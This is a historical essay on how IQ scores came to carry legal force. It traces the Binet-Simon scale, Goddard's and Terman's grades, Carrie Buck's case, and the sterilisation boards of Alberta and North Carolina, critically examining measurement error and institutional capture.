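# Rights allocated by measured intelligence: the history of IQ testing in law and its lessons for AI governance

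## What does an IQ score measure, and how did it become a legal fact?

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares a person's performance on a set of mental tasks with other people's. Modern scales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. These scales descend from a test introduced in Paris in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Within about a decade, American psychologists had turned it into a general scale of human ability. Over the following century, governments used such scores, or the categories they defined, in decisions about who could have children, enter a country, attend an ordinary school, keep custody of a child or face execution. A low score usually worked against the person, but in some settings it brought help or protection from punishment. Debates over whether the legal status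 of AI systems should depend on what tests show they can do now draw on this history.

### A test for the schools of Paris

Because primary schooling was compulsory, French classrooms included many children for whom the ordinary lessons were unsuitable. In October 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction set up a commission on their education that included the psychologist Alfred Binet. The commission decided that no child should be moved from an ordinary school to a special class without a medical and pedagogical examination, but it did not specify how to conduct one. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916), an English edition of Binet and Simon's papers, describes their test as an attempt to supply the missing method.

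Binet and Simon had a low opinion of existing diagnostic practice. Doctors sorted patients into idiots, imbeciles and *débiles* (the mildest grade), but each doctor set his own boundaries between the grades. One child had arrived at an asylum colony with four certificates, which labelled him an imbecile, an idiot, feeble-minded and a degenerate. Binet and Simon also suspected that a physician who ran an institution might unknowingly rate patients low on arrival and higher on departure, which would make his own methods look more effective. They wrote that a place in a special class was no honour and that children who did not belong there should be spared it.

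Binet and Théodore Simon, a young physician, therefore assembled thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner checked whether a child's eyes would follow a lighted match. In harder ones, the child had to repeat three digits or explain how paper differs from cardboard, and in the last, the child had to distinguish between abstract words such as boredom and weariness. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, limited the session to twenty minutes. He gave the child nothing to read or write because he wanted to separate natural intelligence from schooling. He used "intelligence" to mean chiefly judgement, or practical good sense. He considered memory much less important, and was then observing a girl whose memory far exceeded his own but whom he still classed as an imbecile.

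In the same paper, Binet said he would examine the child's present state "and that only". He declined to ask whether a deficiency was inborn or acquired, or to predict whether it would improve. He also denied that the scale was a measure in the strict sense, because intellectual qualities cannot be added together as lengths can. The scale produced a ranking, though he conceded, with important later consequences, that this would serve as a measure "for the necessities of practice".

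In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped the tests by age. According to Minton's *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level"* (1998), a test belonged to the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A child's "mental level" was the age whose typical performance the child matched. In rough outline, scoring started from the highest level the child passed and added a year for every five tests passed above it. For example, if Jean, aged nine, passes the eight-year tests and six of the ten tests at the nine- and ten-year levels, failing two at each, he gains one year and scores nine, exactly normal. Binet and Simon admitted that this rule was a convention and that a different one would have given quite different results. American translators rendered "mental level" as "mental age", which Minton argues implied an orderly progression of development that Binet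 had not intended.

Binet also did not think a low level was permanent. In a 1909 passage quoted in The Hechinger Report's *Reporter's notebook*, he regretted that teachers lose interest in pupils they think are dull. A Macmillan psychology textbook reprints his response to the belief that intelligence is a fixed quantity: "We must protest and act against this brutal pessimism."

Binet shares some responsibility, though, for how others used his tests. In 1908 he and Simon were already recommending them to experts who advised criminal courts on whether an accused person was feeble-minded, and they wanted the army to test its recruits. They also had good evidence that testing could protect people, because scores had helped children whom subjective opinions would have harmed. Of 25 children whom doctors had sent to asylums, three scored at the normal level for their age and two scored a year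 ahead. One of the normal three, a seven-year-old boy, had been certified as idiotic, partly because he could not yet read. An eleven-year-old named Germaine, whom a school had turned away as hopelessly backward, was three years behind in her lessons but barely one year behind on the test.

### Goddard's grades and Terman's quotient

Henry Goddard directed a research laboratory at a New Jersey institution for the feeble-minded, the period's legal and medical label for people whom officials judged to have low intelligence. He came across the tests on a visit to Brussels in 1908. He at first thought the age scale "too easy, too simple", but when he tried it on the children at his institution, he found that it agreed with what the staff already believed about them. By 1916, according to his introduction to the papers of Binet and Simon, his laboratory had given out 22,000 copies of a pamphlet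 describing the tests and 88,000 record forms. The pamphlet condensed the 90 pages of the 1908 article into 16, so most of the article's warnings were very likely left out. Clara Harrison Town, who translated Binet and Simon's *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (1913), complained in her preface that people were applying the method with little more guidance than the list of tests.

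Goddard also coined the word "moron", from the Greek for foolish, because English had no separate term for Binet's *débile*. In 1910 he published a set of grades, each with a band of mental ages, that remained the standard nomenclature for decades. The bands owed much to Binet, who had already matched the three conditions to stages of language. In his scheme, the idiot does not speak, the imbecile speaks but does not learn to write, and the moron can learn to read and write. According to the Eugenics Archive, an online history of the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children, Goddard worried that people might mistake morons for normal and campaigned for mass testing to find them. Winston (2020), in *Scientific Racism and North American Psychology*, writes that Binet had not set out to show that intelligence was inherited, whereas Goddard wanted to explain how feeble-mindedness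 passed down families and produced poverty and crime. Goddard later tested immigrants landing at Ellis Island.

A mental age means little without the real age beside it. A child of three who is a year behind has a serious delay, while a child of ten who is a year behind is close to average. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing one age by the other, and Lewis Terman of Stanford University built the ratio into his American revision of the test:

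IQ = 100 × mental age / chronological age

Terman (1916), in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, attached labels to the results.

| Grade | Goddard's mental age for adults, 1910 | Terman's IQ, 1916 |
|---|---|---|
| Idiot | up to 3 | below 20 or 25 |
| Imbecile | 3 to 7 | 20 or 25 to 50 |
| Moron | 8 to 12 | mostly 50 to 70 |

The formula doesn't work for adults, because performance on these tests stops improving in the middle teens and dividing mental age by actual age would then lower a person's IQ every year. A man of 60 with a mental age of 12 would have an IQ of 20. Terman therefore counted anybody over 16 as exactly 16, although he conceded that nobody knew precisely where growth stopped. With the same test answers, an 18-year-old with a mental age of 12 scores 100 × 12/18 = 67 without this cap and 100 × 12/16 = 75 with it. Terman diagnosed "definite feeble-mindedness" below 70, so the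 18-year-old would receive that diagnosis only without the cap.

The quotient also introduced the forecast that Binet had refused to make. Terman expected a child one year behind at age three to be two years behind at six, three at nine and four at twelve, which implies that the ratio stays at 67 for life. The ratio stays constant only if the child's mental growth keeps a steady pace. Terman's case notes contain many predictions based on this assumption. He wrote that one seven-year-old girl would probably never pass the mental level of eight.

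### What 70 means on the modern scale

Later tests dropped the ratio, though they kept the name. A modern "deviation" IQ compares a person with a sample of people of the same age:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (person's result − average for the age group) / standard deviation of the age group

IQ tests no longer use mental age, and they compare a 60-year-old only with a sample of other 60-year-olds. The sample has to be fairly recent, because average performance has risen over time (the Flynn effect), so old norms inflate scores.

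Legal consequences most often begin or end at a score of 70, which on this scale is 30 points, or two standard deviations, below the mean. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 2.3% of people fall below 70. Raising the cutoff to 75 increases the share to about 4.8%, more than doubling the number of people affected.

The share of people who score 70 or below has varied between tests. Among the thousand children Terman tested, the lowest 1% scored in that range. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, more than 2% of people do. An IQ is closer to a rank than to a quantity like weight. If a statute or diagnostic manual keeps 70 as its cutoff when the test changes, it may cover different people without anyone having decided that it should.

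### Error, reliability and validity

The same person, tested twice, will rarely get the same score. Attention wanders, a guess comes off, the examiner is brisk or kind. Psychologists summarise this unsteadiness with a test's reliability, a figure between 0 and 1 which says how far differences between people's scores would persist if chance were taken out. From it comes the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a person's score on one sitting and their average over many hypothetical sittings:

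standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.96, the standard error is 15 × √0.04 = 15 × 0.2 = 3 points. About two-thirds of a person's scores fall within 3 points of their long-run average, and about 95% fall within 6. A reported score of 72 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 66 to 78. That is good reliability for a test; at 0.90, the standard error would be 4.7 points.

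Construct validity, unlike reliability, is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight every morning is highly reliable, but it has no validity as a measure of honesty. Similarly, a court can infer from a small standard error that a person would probably get a similar IQ score on a second sitting, but not that the score tracks intelligence, or that intelligence in the test's sense is what should matter legally.

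Terman's case for the validity of his scale relied partly on agreement among its parts. He kept an individual test if children who did well on the whole scale also did well on it, but this agreement cannot show that the scale measures intelligence. For an outside check, he compared IQs with teachers' ratings and found a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. He wrote that either the tests or the teachers had made "a good many mistakes", and concluded that the fault lay with the teachers. The worst disagreements involved children who were too old or too young for their grade, and teachers had judged them against classmates of a different age. This is a fair point, and Binet would have agreed with it. But Terman then counted the disagreements as further support for the test, which meant the comparison was no longer a check because any result would have confirmed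 the test.

### From the score to the legal consequence

An IQ score gains legal force in three steps, usually taken by different people. First, a legislature names a category of person and attaches a consequence to it. Experts then define the category and set a cutoff score. Finally, an official, such as a judge, school administrator or board member, has a particular person tested and compares the score with the cutoff.

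The middle step, drawing the line that turns a score into a category, largely determines the outcome, and legislators may never see it. Laws of the eugenic period rarely mentioned intelligence tests, the Eugenics Archive notes, although the boards that carried out those laws relied on the tests in theory. The definition in general use around 1916, which London's Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons had framed and an English royal commission had adopted, defined a feeble-minded person in social terms, as someone who, because of a mental defect from birth or an early age, could not compete on equal terms with normal people or manage his affairs "with ordinary prudence". Terman found this too vague and too lenient, since by his estimate it let hundreds of thousands of people pass as normal. He proposed to supplement it with the IQ and to treat everyone below 70 as feeble-minded. He also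 thought that the state should take such children into custody by adolescence, "for its own protection". Yet he had written a few pages earlier that the boundaries between his groups were "absolutely arbitrary, a matter of definition only". An official who later receives the number sees a fact about the person, with no sign that someone chose where to draw the line.

It is reasonable to defend IQ cutoffs on the grounds that the law needs lines and many of them are arbitrary. A person's judgement does not suddenly change at eighteen, for example. A score that anyone can check also gives some protection against the kind of doctor who called a normal boy an idiot. But IQ cutoffs differ from age limits in that test scores have a substantial margin of error, while a birth certificate has almost none. Age limits also apply to everyone, whereas IQ cutoffs apply only to people whom somebody has chosen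 to test.

The harm a measurement error can do depends on how the law uses the score. Some laws take rights away from people who score below a cutoff, allowing them to be confined or sterilised. Others give low scorers protection, such as extra teaching or exemption from the death penalty. Suppose the cutoff is 70 and the standard error is 3 points. A woman whose average over many sittings would be 72 has roughly one chance in four of scoring under 70 on a given day, and under a sterilisation law she could be sterilised because of that score. A man whose average would be 68 has the same chance of scoring over 70, and could then be executed where a lower score would have exempted him. A rule that gives people the benefit of the doubt therefore has to treat borderline scores as above the cutoff in the first case and below it in the second.

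The motives of the people around the test also reverse depending on what the result decides. Binet warned in 1905, before any legislature had taken an interest in his scale, that parents who wanted to keep a child in the ordinary school would swear that the child understood everything. Parents who hoped for free board and lodging at an institution might instead coach the child to fail.

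## How did low test scores come to justify sterilisation?

Indiana's legislature passed the first American law for eugenic sterilisation in 1907, a year before Goddard came across Binet's tests in Brussels. *Carrie Buck's Daughter* (Gould, 1985) reports that the law covered inmates of prisons, mental hospitals and homes for the feeble-minded. The state could sterilise those it judged insane, idiotic or imbecile, along with rapists and other criminals whom a board of experts recommended. Doctors therefore had to assign people to these categories by personal opinion, which Binet had found unreliable in France. Gould attributes the law's timing to the political rise of eugenics and to new surgery. By the 1890s surgeons could replace castration with vasectomy for men and salpingectomy, the cutting and tying of the Fallopian tubes, for women.

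In Virginia, too, the category of feeble-mindedness came before the test for it. Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, traced the state's laws through the private papers of the men behind them. In 1912 the legislature paid for the state colony for epileptics, near Lynchburg, to take in feeble-minded patients as well, starting with women aged twelve to forty-five, so that they would not have children. The state did not define feeble-mindedness by the Binet-Simon scale until 1916, in a statute that also required examiners to use the scale.

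Officials did not always require a low test score. In the autumn of 1916 Richmond police arrested Willie Mallory, a sawmill worker's wife, and a commission examined her for feeble-mindedness. She later testified that a doctor asked whether she could tell if there was salt in bread, and whether a picture on the wall showed a dog or a lady. By her account he then said "I can't get that woman in", and a probation officer suggested writing that she was unable to control her nerves. She was sent to Virginia's colony for epileptics and the feeble-minded, where the superintendent, Albert Priddy, sterilised her and one of her daughters. Mallory sued him for $5,000. The jury accepted his defence that the operation was medically necessary, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop sterilising patients until the law changed.

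Priddy got his law in March 1924, after a budget crisis had persuaded the governor and the state hospital board that sterilisation would free beds. Aubrey Strode, the former state senator who drafted it, knew that several state courts had struck down earlier statutes, partly because they applied only to people in institutions. The Michigan Bar Journal's *Haynes v Lapeer Circuit Judge* (2009) relates that Michigan's Supreme Court did so in 1918, but on grounds narrow enough that it could uphold a new law in 1925. Strode could not remove the restriction to institutions, but he added requirements for notice to the patient, a guardian, a hearing before the institution's board, and appeals to the courts.

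The Act set two main conditions, neither of which specified a test score. The inmate had to be "insane, idiotic, imbecile, feeble-minded or epileptic", and also had to be, by the laws of heredity, the probable parent of "socially inadequate offspring likewise afflicted". Strode took the phrase about social inadequacy from a model law by Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, a New York institution that collected family histories. Laughlin's list of the socially inadequate included orphans, tramps and paupers.

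### Carrie Buck's commitment and her score

In January 1924, a commission of two doctors and a justice of the peace declared Carrie Buck feeble-minded. She was seventeen, unmarried and seven months pregnant. She had lived with foster parents, J. T. and Alice Dobbs, in Charlottesville since she was three or four. Buck later said that Mrs Dobbs's nephew had raped her in the summer of 1923. A social worker testified that Mr Dobbs had reported the pregnancy and wanted Buck sent to an institution.

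The Dobbses' evidence was inconsistent. They claimed in their petition that Carrie's symptoms had appeared at ten or eleven, but at the hearing they claimed to have noticed them since her birth, years before she came to live with them. According to a Cato Institute account of the hearing, the answer to a question about how her peculiarity showed itself was "Peculiar actions". Gould, who read the transcript, found that nobody had yet given her the Stanford-Binet, Terman's version of the test. Carrie gave birth to a daughter, Vivian, in March, and in June she entered the Colony, where her mother, Emma, was already a patient.

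The score therefore came after the decision it appeared to support. By the time of the sterilisation trial in November, Priddy was reporting a mental age of nine for Carrie, who was eighteen, and of seven years and eleven months for Emma, who was about fifty-two. Terman capped adult age at sixteen when calculating IQ, which gives scores of 100 × 9/16 = 56 for Carrie and 100 × 7.92/16 = 49.5 for Emma. The Colony, which wanted to carry out the sterilisation, had tested Emma itself, and Priddy had sent some of his staff to Goddard for training.

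The experts also disagreed about what the numbers meant. In DocsTeach's *Testimony of Dr. A.S. Priddy from Hearing on Appeal* (1924), a National Archives transcript, Priddy calls Carrie a middle-grade moron. Under cross-examination he said that a mental age of eight to ten was low-grade and twelve was middle-grade, then called her middle-grade again. Gould writes that both Carrie and Emma ranked technically as imbeciles, a grade he puts at six to nine years. Lombardo disagrees, and usage at the time mostly supports him. *The Kallikaks of Kansas*, by the Commission on Provision for the Feeble-Minded, put imbeciles at three to seven years, as Goddard had. That range clearly excludes Carrie, but Emma, whose mental age was a month short of eight, was near its upper limit.

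### The baby and the expert who never met her

Vivian was about seven months old at the trial. Caroline Wilhelm, a Red Cross social worker, had compared her with the Dobbses' own grandchild, who was three days older, and thought Vivian less responsive. She told the court that the baby had a look that was "not quite normal, but just what it is, I can't tell". She conceded that knowing the mother might have prejudiced her. Gould calls this the only evidence against the child, but according to DNALC's *Vivian Dobbs*, a photograph suggests that Arthur Estabrook, a eugenics researcher, also tested her by holding a coin before her eyes, and that she failed to focus on it. Estabrook had spent a single day with the three Bucks, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell*, and told the court that they probably came from "a defective strain".

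Laughlin prepared his deposition, printed as *Analysis of the Hereditary Nature of Carrie Buck*, without going to Virginia. He began by "granting the truth" of information Priddy had mailed him, which included the mental ages, a charge of lifelong immorality, and the remark that the family belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of Southern whites. He argued that environment might explain one feeble-minded child in a normal family but was unlikely to explain two by the same mother, and that if the mother was feeble-minded too, the case for inheritance was overwhelming. He added that Carrie had left her mother at four for a better home and still reached only the sixth grade.

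Laughlin's argument needed more evidence than Priddy had given him. Priddy's written account contained no test result for Carrie's brothers or sister. He had counted about eight other Bucks and Harlows (Emma's maiden name) among his patients, but told the court "I won't vouch for their relationship". Carrie had reached the sixth grade after five years at school, which is ordinary progress. Cullen-DuPont writes in *Buck v. Bell: 1927* that the Dobbses then took her out of school to do more of the housework.

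A competent lawyer could have raised all this. Carrie's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a boyhood friend of Strode, who represented the Colony. Whitehead had sat on the Colony's first board and had moved to approve Priddy's sterilisations there, which numbered more than two dozen. The Colony paid his fees, and one of its buildings bore his name. These ties were not well hidden. When Priddy mentioned two former patients, Whitehead asked the stenographer to note that he knew them "through being a member of the Special Board of Directors". He called no witnesses. In December 1925, after Whitehead had lost in Virginia's highest court, he and Strode appeared before the Colony's board to report that the case was "in admirable shape" for the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead intended to lose, and the board's minutes are hard to explain any other way.

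### Holmes's reasoning

The Supreme Court upheld the order by eight votes to one in May 1927. Justice Pierce Butler dissented without writing an opinion. Oliver Wendell Holmes's majority opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) never mentions a mental age or a test. Holmes described Carrie as the feeble-minded daughter of a feeble-minded mother and the mother of a feeble-minded child, taking those facts from the lower court.

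Holmes found no fault with the procedure. On the substance, he held that the Court could not deny that the legislature's grounds existed, "and, if they exist, they justify the result". He argued that since the nation may call on its best citizens to die in war, it can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". He also wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". He dismissed the complaint that the law spared feeble-minded people outside institutions, reasoning that each patient sterilised and released would make room for another. The opinion's best-known sentence, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", labelled Carrie, Emma and a baby imbeciles, a term Priddy had not used for Carrie or Emma.

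The vaccination precedent concerned a Massachusetts law that fined people five dollars for refusing. Whitehead did not contrast this fine with permanent mutilation, or question the science of eugenics, until he petitioned for a rehearing after the public had begun to protest. The Court denied the petition. John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy as superintendent, sterilised Carrie Buck on 19 October 1927.

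### Would an accurate score have saved her?

Lombardo found Carrie's school records, in which a teacher rated her conduct and lessons "very good" and recommended her for promotion. He also met her before she died in 1983. She read newspapers daily, and mental health professionals who examined her late in life found no intellectual disability. Vivian died at eight. Her school reports, which Lombardo passed to Gould, cover four terms. She earned mostly Bs and Cs, made the honour roll in April 1931, failed mathematics and spelling the next autumn and repeated the term successfully. Gould judged her a "quite average student".

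This evidence makes it very hard to believe that a mental age of nine described Carrie's ability, though it doesn't show how the examiner arrived at that figure. She took the test in the year she gave birth, was separated from her baby and entered an institution, and any of those might have lowered her result. Vivian's grades also undermine the inference from the score to heredity, since the state's case had relied on her as the third generation. Even a correct score would not have shown why it was low, because a mother and daughter who both do badly on a test may share genes, poverty or poor schooling.

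The last step, from heredity to the loss of a right, doesn't depend on the test. If Carrie's true mental age had been nine and her condition inherited, Holmes's argument would have been no better or worse. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Encyclopedia Virginia quotes, objected in 1929 that American states were letting moral disapproval "masquerade in the guise of science". But he allowed that better knowledge might one day justify wider sterilisation, so a perfect test could have persuaded him. Pope Pius XI rejected eugenic sterilisation on principle in 1930, and no improvement in testing would have met his objection. Lombardo warns that his own discovery that Carrie did not fit the law should not imply approval of surgery on people who did.

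An accurate high score might have helped Carrie in court if she had had an honest lawyer. But the Colony might equally have looked for another label, as it had with Willie Mallory. The Act also covered epilepsy, and the Dobbses had once said that she was epileptic.

Among women already in the Colony, a higher score could make sterilisation more likely. Priddy agreed with Whitehead that the "high grades" were the ones to operate on and release, and that sterilising an "idiot" would not benefit society because such patients were not expected to have children. He had 75 to 100 women in mind. Keeping Carrie through her childbearing years would cost the state about $200 a year for thirty years, or $6,000, whereas after an operation she could go out to domestic service.

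Priddy's most humane argument was that sterilisation was a kindness. He said that the women "clamor for it" because it meant liberty, marriage and wages instead of decades of confinement, and that none of the roughly sixty he had placed in homes had come back. Many women might well have preferred the operation if the alternative really was lifelong custody. But the state had created that alternative, and it had confined Carrie on the word of a family that was willing to take her back once she was sterile.

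### What Skinner left standing

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) the Supreme Court struck down a law under which Oklahoma could sterilise people with three convictions for certain felonies. Jack Skinner had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. The law exempted embezzlers, and the Court held that the state could not sterilise a thief while sparing an embezzler who had taken the same amount. Justice William O. Douglas called the right to have children one of "the basic civil rights of man". Chief Justice Harlan Stone concurred, but on the ground that Skinner had never had a hearing on whether his criminal tendencies were inheritable.

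*Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) made sterilisation laws much harder to defend, but Justice Douglas distinguished *Buck v. Bell* rather than overruling it. He repeated Holmes's point that sterilisation in Virginia allowed patients to be released, which opened places for others. Virginia's Act also disclaimed any purpose of punishment, so a ruling about convicts did not apply to it. The Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck*. Virginia continued sterilising patients until 1972 and repealed the Act in 1974.

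### How many people, and how many because of a score?

Estimates of total US sterilisations range from more than 50,000, in Cullen-DuPont's account, to almost 70,000, in Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell*, which attributes about 20,000 to California. Lombardo gives 60,000, including some 8,300 in Virginia between 1927 and 1972. Sources differ on the growth after 1927. Encyclopedia Virginia counts 8,515 operations nationwide from 1907 to 1927 and almost 28,000 in the following decade, which would make over 36,000 by 1937, while Gould gives about 20,000 by January 1935. It seems more likely that 28,000 was the running total by 1937, which would be consistent with Gould's figure. Even on that reading, the total more than tripled in the decade after the Court's decision.

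None of these totals separates the people officials sterilised because of a test from those they sterilised for other reasons. IQ scores cannot account for all 60,000 or so, because the laws also covered people classed as insane or epileptic, for whom no score was necessary, and some states added alcoholism, blindness or deafness. Testing must have mattered most for people classed as feeble-minded, especially those in Goddard's "moron" grade. Yet in the two Virginia cases with the fullest records, officials committed Willie Mallory because of a remark about her nerves and Carrie Buck on the word of her foster parents. Carrie's score came later, when the Colony needed evidence for a court.

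## How did the boards that applied the scores come to serve other ends?

The colony that wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck also supplied the evidence against her. Alberta and North Carolina gave the decision to a permanent province-wide or statewide board, which could in principle have checked what the institutions told it. Both boards worked into the 1970s and approved thousands of sterilisations. Their records raise the suspicion of capture, in which an institution set up to apply a measure comes to serve the people who run, fund or use it.

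Decisions that the law did not authorise and that suited particular people would be better evidence of capture than harm alone. So would decisions that depended more on who brought the case than on the patient's condition. A board that sterilises thousands of people because a legislature told it to does serious harm, but it is doing the job it was given.

### Alberta's board and its 4,785 cases

Alberta's Sexual Sterilization Act of 1928 originally applied to patients about to leave a mental hospital, according to Caulfield and Robertson's *Eugenic Policies in Alberta*. A board of four, two of them doctors, could order sterilization if all four agreed that a patient might safely go home once "the danger of procreation" was gone. The patient, or a relative if the patient was incapable, also had to consent. John MacEachran, a philosopher at the University of Alberta, chaired the board from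 1929 to 1965. Members usually interviewed the patient briefly and otherwise relied on a summary sheet, prepared in advance, with the family history, the diagnosis and any IQ result.

Grekul, Krahn and Odynak (2004), in *Sterilizing the “Feeble-minded”*, went through the minutes of all 398 of the board's meetings. The board considered 4,785 cases, passed 4,739 (99%), deferred the other 46 and refused none. Meetings covered an average of 13 cases, and they estimate that each case got about 13 minutes at most. Wahlsten (1997), in *Leilani Muir versus the Philosopher King*, puts the time at about an hour per case in the early years and five minutes or less after 1937. The board's final report lists 2,832 completed operations.

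An approval rate of 99% is suspicious but not conclusive, since a careful board would also approve nearly everything if the hospitals sent it only clear cases. The sources of the cases are more revealing. Four institutions supplied almost all of them. The mental hospital at Ponoka presented about 8% of its patients each year in the 1930s and about 1% by the 1960s. The Provincial Training School in Red Deer, which held children classed as mentally defective, presented about 5% a year in both decades. It's hard to believe that the need for sterilisation fell eightfold at one institution and stayed level at the other. Grekul and colleagues think the school's officials probably stayed enthusiastic for longer. Ponoka's doctors may also have tired of presenting patients who could refuse.

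Patients and relatives had often withheld consent. In 1937 the government dropped the consent requirement for anyone diagnosed as "mentally defective" but kept it for psychotic patients. The same amendment let the board act where parenthood risked mental injury to the patient or the children, so the board no longer had to find that a condition was hereditary.

The diagnosis now largely determined whether the operation took place. Over the board's lifetime, 89% of the people it approved without any consent condition had the operation, compared with 15% of those whose own consent was the only condition. Wahlsten blames the unperformed operations mainly on a shortage of resources during the Depression and the war. That may explain some of the delay, but not easily so large a gap between two groups that came before the same board. The patient's consent was required in only 1% of the training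 school's cases, but in 59% of Ponoka's.

Some groups also lost their veto more often than others. Aboriginal people made up 2–3% of Alberta's population but 6% of the board's cases. About 77% of them were diagnosed as "mentally defective", compared with 55% of all patients. Surgeons eventually sterilised 74% of the Aboriginal people presented to the board, compared with 60% of everyone presented. Women were a minority of the patients in the main institutions but a majority of those presented. The board relied on IQ scores mostly for children labelled mentally defective, who were the patients least able to object.

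### Leilani Muir's score of 64

Leilani Muir was born in 1944 into a poor family in Calgary. Her mother tried to starve her and, by Muir's account, tried several times to get rid of her. In July 1955, just before Muir's eleventh birthday, her mother left her at the training school in Red Deer. Nobody had given the girl an IQ test, and no social worker had visited the home. The superintendent, L. J. le Vann, completed the medical certificate four days later. In the space for facts indicating mental deficiency, he wrote "Pleasant looking child. Talks easily and volubly", and he left the space for an IQ result blank. A month later, a provincial clinic told him that its psychiatrist suspected an emotional problem rather than a primary mental deficiency.

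The school required consent to sterilisation for admission. Muir's mother apparently signed the form in the name of her boyfriend, who had no legal authority over the child.

In November 1957, a week before the board was to hear her case, staff took Muir to Calgary for a test. She scored 70 on the verbal part, 64 on the performance part and 64 overall. In its summary, the school called her a "Mental defective Moron", although it also praised her reading, spelling and arithmetic. It complained of her temper and noted that at thirteen she had shown "a definite interest in the opposite sex". MacEachran and the other three members ordered the operation. In January 1959 a surgeon, with le Vann assisting, destroyed her Fallopian tubes and removed her healthy appendix, though they had told her only about the appendix.

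The board's written order to sterilize Muir cited the danger that she would transmit her disability. But the Act concerned patients who could leave once they were sterile, and the school planned to keep Muir under strict supervision for years. Wahlsten concludes that the operation spared the staff from worrying about a pregnancy among the inmates. If he is right, this is a clear case of capture, because the board used a power meant for releasing patients to make it easier to hold one.

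Muir left in 1965 against the superintendent's wishes, worked as a waitress and married. She spent about fifteen years trying to find out why she could not conceive and whether doctors could repair the damage. In 1989, when she sought help for depression, an examiner tested her again and she scored 89, which was 25 points higher than her first score. If each test had a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 4.2, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Her childhood, her poor schooling and the circumstances of the first test are more likely causes. Children at the school knew that a trip to Calgary meant a hearing would follow.

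Muir sued the province. By the trial in 1995, it had accepted that it sterilised her wrongfully, and it left the amount of damages to the court. Justice Joanne Veit gave judgment on 25 January 1996 (Gibbons, *Leilani Muir Sues Her Majesty the Queen in Right of Alberta*). She found that Muir had normal intelligence, that the school had detained her improperly for a decade, and that the sterilisation was "so high-handed and so contemptuous of the statutory authority" that it offended the court's sense of decency. She awarded Muir 740,780 Canadian dollars, and later 230,000 in costs. She awarded nothing for lost education or earnings, for lack of proof.

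Muir's case may not be typical, because the first person to sue is likely to have an unusually strong claim. Later plaintiffs relied on Veit's reasons to argue that the board had routinely broken the law, according to Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication. Nobody can now check that claim against every case file, because the provincial archives kept 861 and destroyed the rest in 1988.

### From institutions to welfare clients in North Carolina

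North Carolina's Supreme Court struck down the state's 1929 sterilisation law in 1933 because it gave people no notice and no hearing. Within weeks, the legislature created a Eugenics Board of five state officials to provide both. Nichols's *Eugenics Board of North Carolina (1933–1977)* gives an estimate of 7,600 sterilisations under the programme between 1929 and 1974.

The state's programmes counted anyone with an IQ below 70 as feeble-minded. *A Great Blessing to Defective Humanity* (Krome-Lukens, 2009) reports that, in practice, many of the people given this label were simply poor and uneducated, or had offended social workers' standards of sexual conduct. Officials were likely to screen a woman for feeble-mindedness if she had a child outside marriage.

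A cutoff affects only the people whom officials choose to test. Suppose they test only unmarried mothers on relief and sterilise those who score below 70. Even if every score were accurate, the programme would still be a way of reducing births in that group.

North Carolina's officials were unusually free to choose in this way. Other states' laws applied only to inmates of institutions, but in North Carolina local welfare officials could recommend clients who lived at home. In 1947 the state increased the board's budget so that it could hire full-time staff. In 1948 the board circulated a manual encouraging welfare and medical officials to refer people, so it was soliciting the petitions it was supposed to judge. It had complained in its reports that there were too few operations to alter the population's heredity. In the 1950s and 1960s it approved operations on more than 4,600 people. The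 board classed about 83% of the operations between July 1958 and June 1968 as non-institutional.

The historian Johanna Schoen, cited by Krome-Lukens, found that eugenic concerns marked the early years of sterilisation, but that by the 1950s and 1960s it had become a way to regulate sexual behaviour and limit the welfare rolls. Fewer than 17% of the people sterilised up to 1936 were black, in a state whose population was about 30% black. Black people became the majority of those sterilised around 1956 to 1958. Krome-Lukens attributes this partly to their gradually gaining access to social services, which brought them into contact with the officials who filed petitions.

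Researchers at the Sterilization and Social Justice Lab describe one such case in The Conversation. In August 1964 the board considered a 20-year-old black single mother, whom they call Bertha, at a segregated institution in Goldsboro. The board cited her IQ of 62 and her "aggressive behavior and sexual promiscuity", and recommended the "protection of sterilization". A guardian signed the form without her input. From 1950 to 1966, according to the researchers' preliminary figures, black women were sterilised at more than three times the rate of white women.

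Schoen found that some poor women sought sterilization themselves because they had no access to medical contraception and were worn down by repeated pregnancies. Having to get the board's approval for birth control was demeaning for them.

### What county figures can and can't show about intent

The economists Gregory Price, William Darity and Rhonda Sharpe tried to establish statistically whom the programme targeted. Their 2020 study drew wide attention for its conclusion, "genocide by any other name" (quoted in Hubbard 2020, *New paper examines disproportionate effect of eugenics on North Carolina's black population*). The study extends Price and Darity's 2010 paper, *The economics of race and eugenic sterilization in North Carolina*, and covers 1958 to 1968 because earlier figures did not separate the state's 100 counties (History News Network, *North Carolina Committed Genocide Against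 Black People from 1958-1968, Duke Researchers Say*).

The economists started from the idea of a "surplus population", meaning people outside the labour force who might need public support. They estimated this surplus for each racial group by predicting the group's population in a county from the county's poverty rate and counting any excess over the prediction. They then tested whether counties with a larger surplus of a given group carried out more sterilisations, controlling for population density or the number of poor residents.

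Sterilisations rose with the black surplus in five of the economists' six main models, while the white surplus had a significant effect in only two. When they added controls for income, poverty and the use of state psychiatric hospitals, the black surplus remained significant in four of the six models and the white surplus in none. In these fuller models, the link with the black surplus held for total and non-institutional operations but disappeared for those inside institutions, as one would expect if the welfare route drove the pattern.

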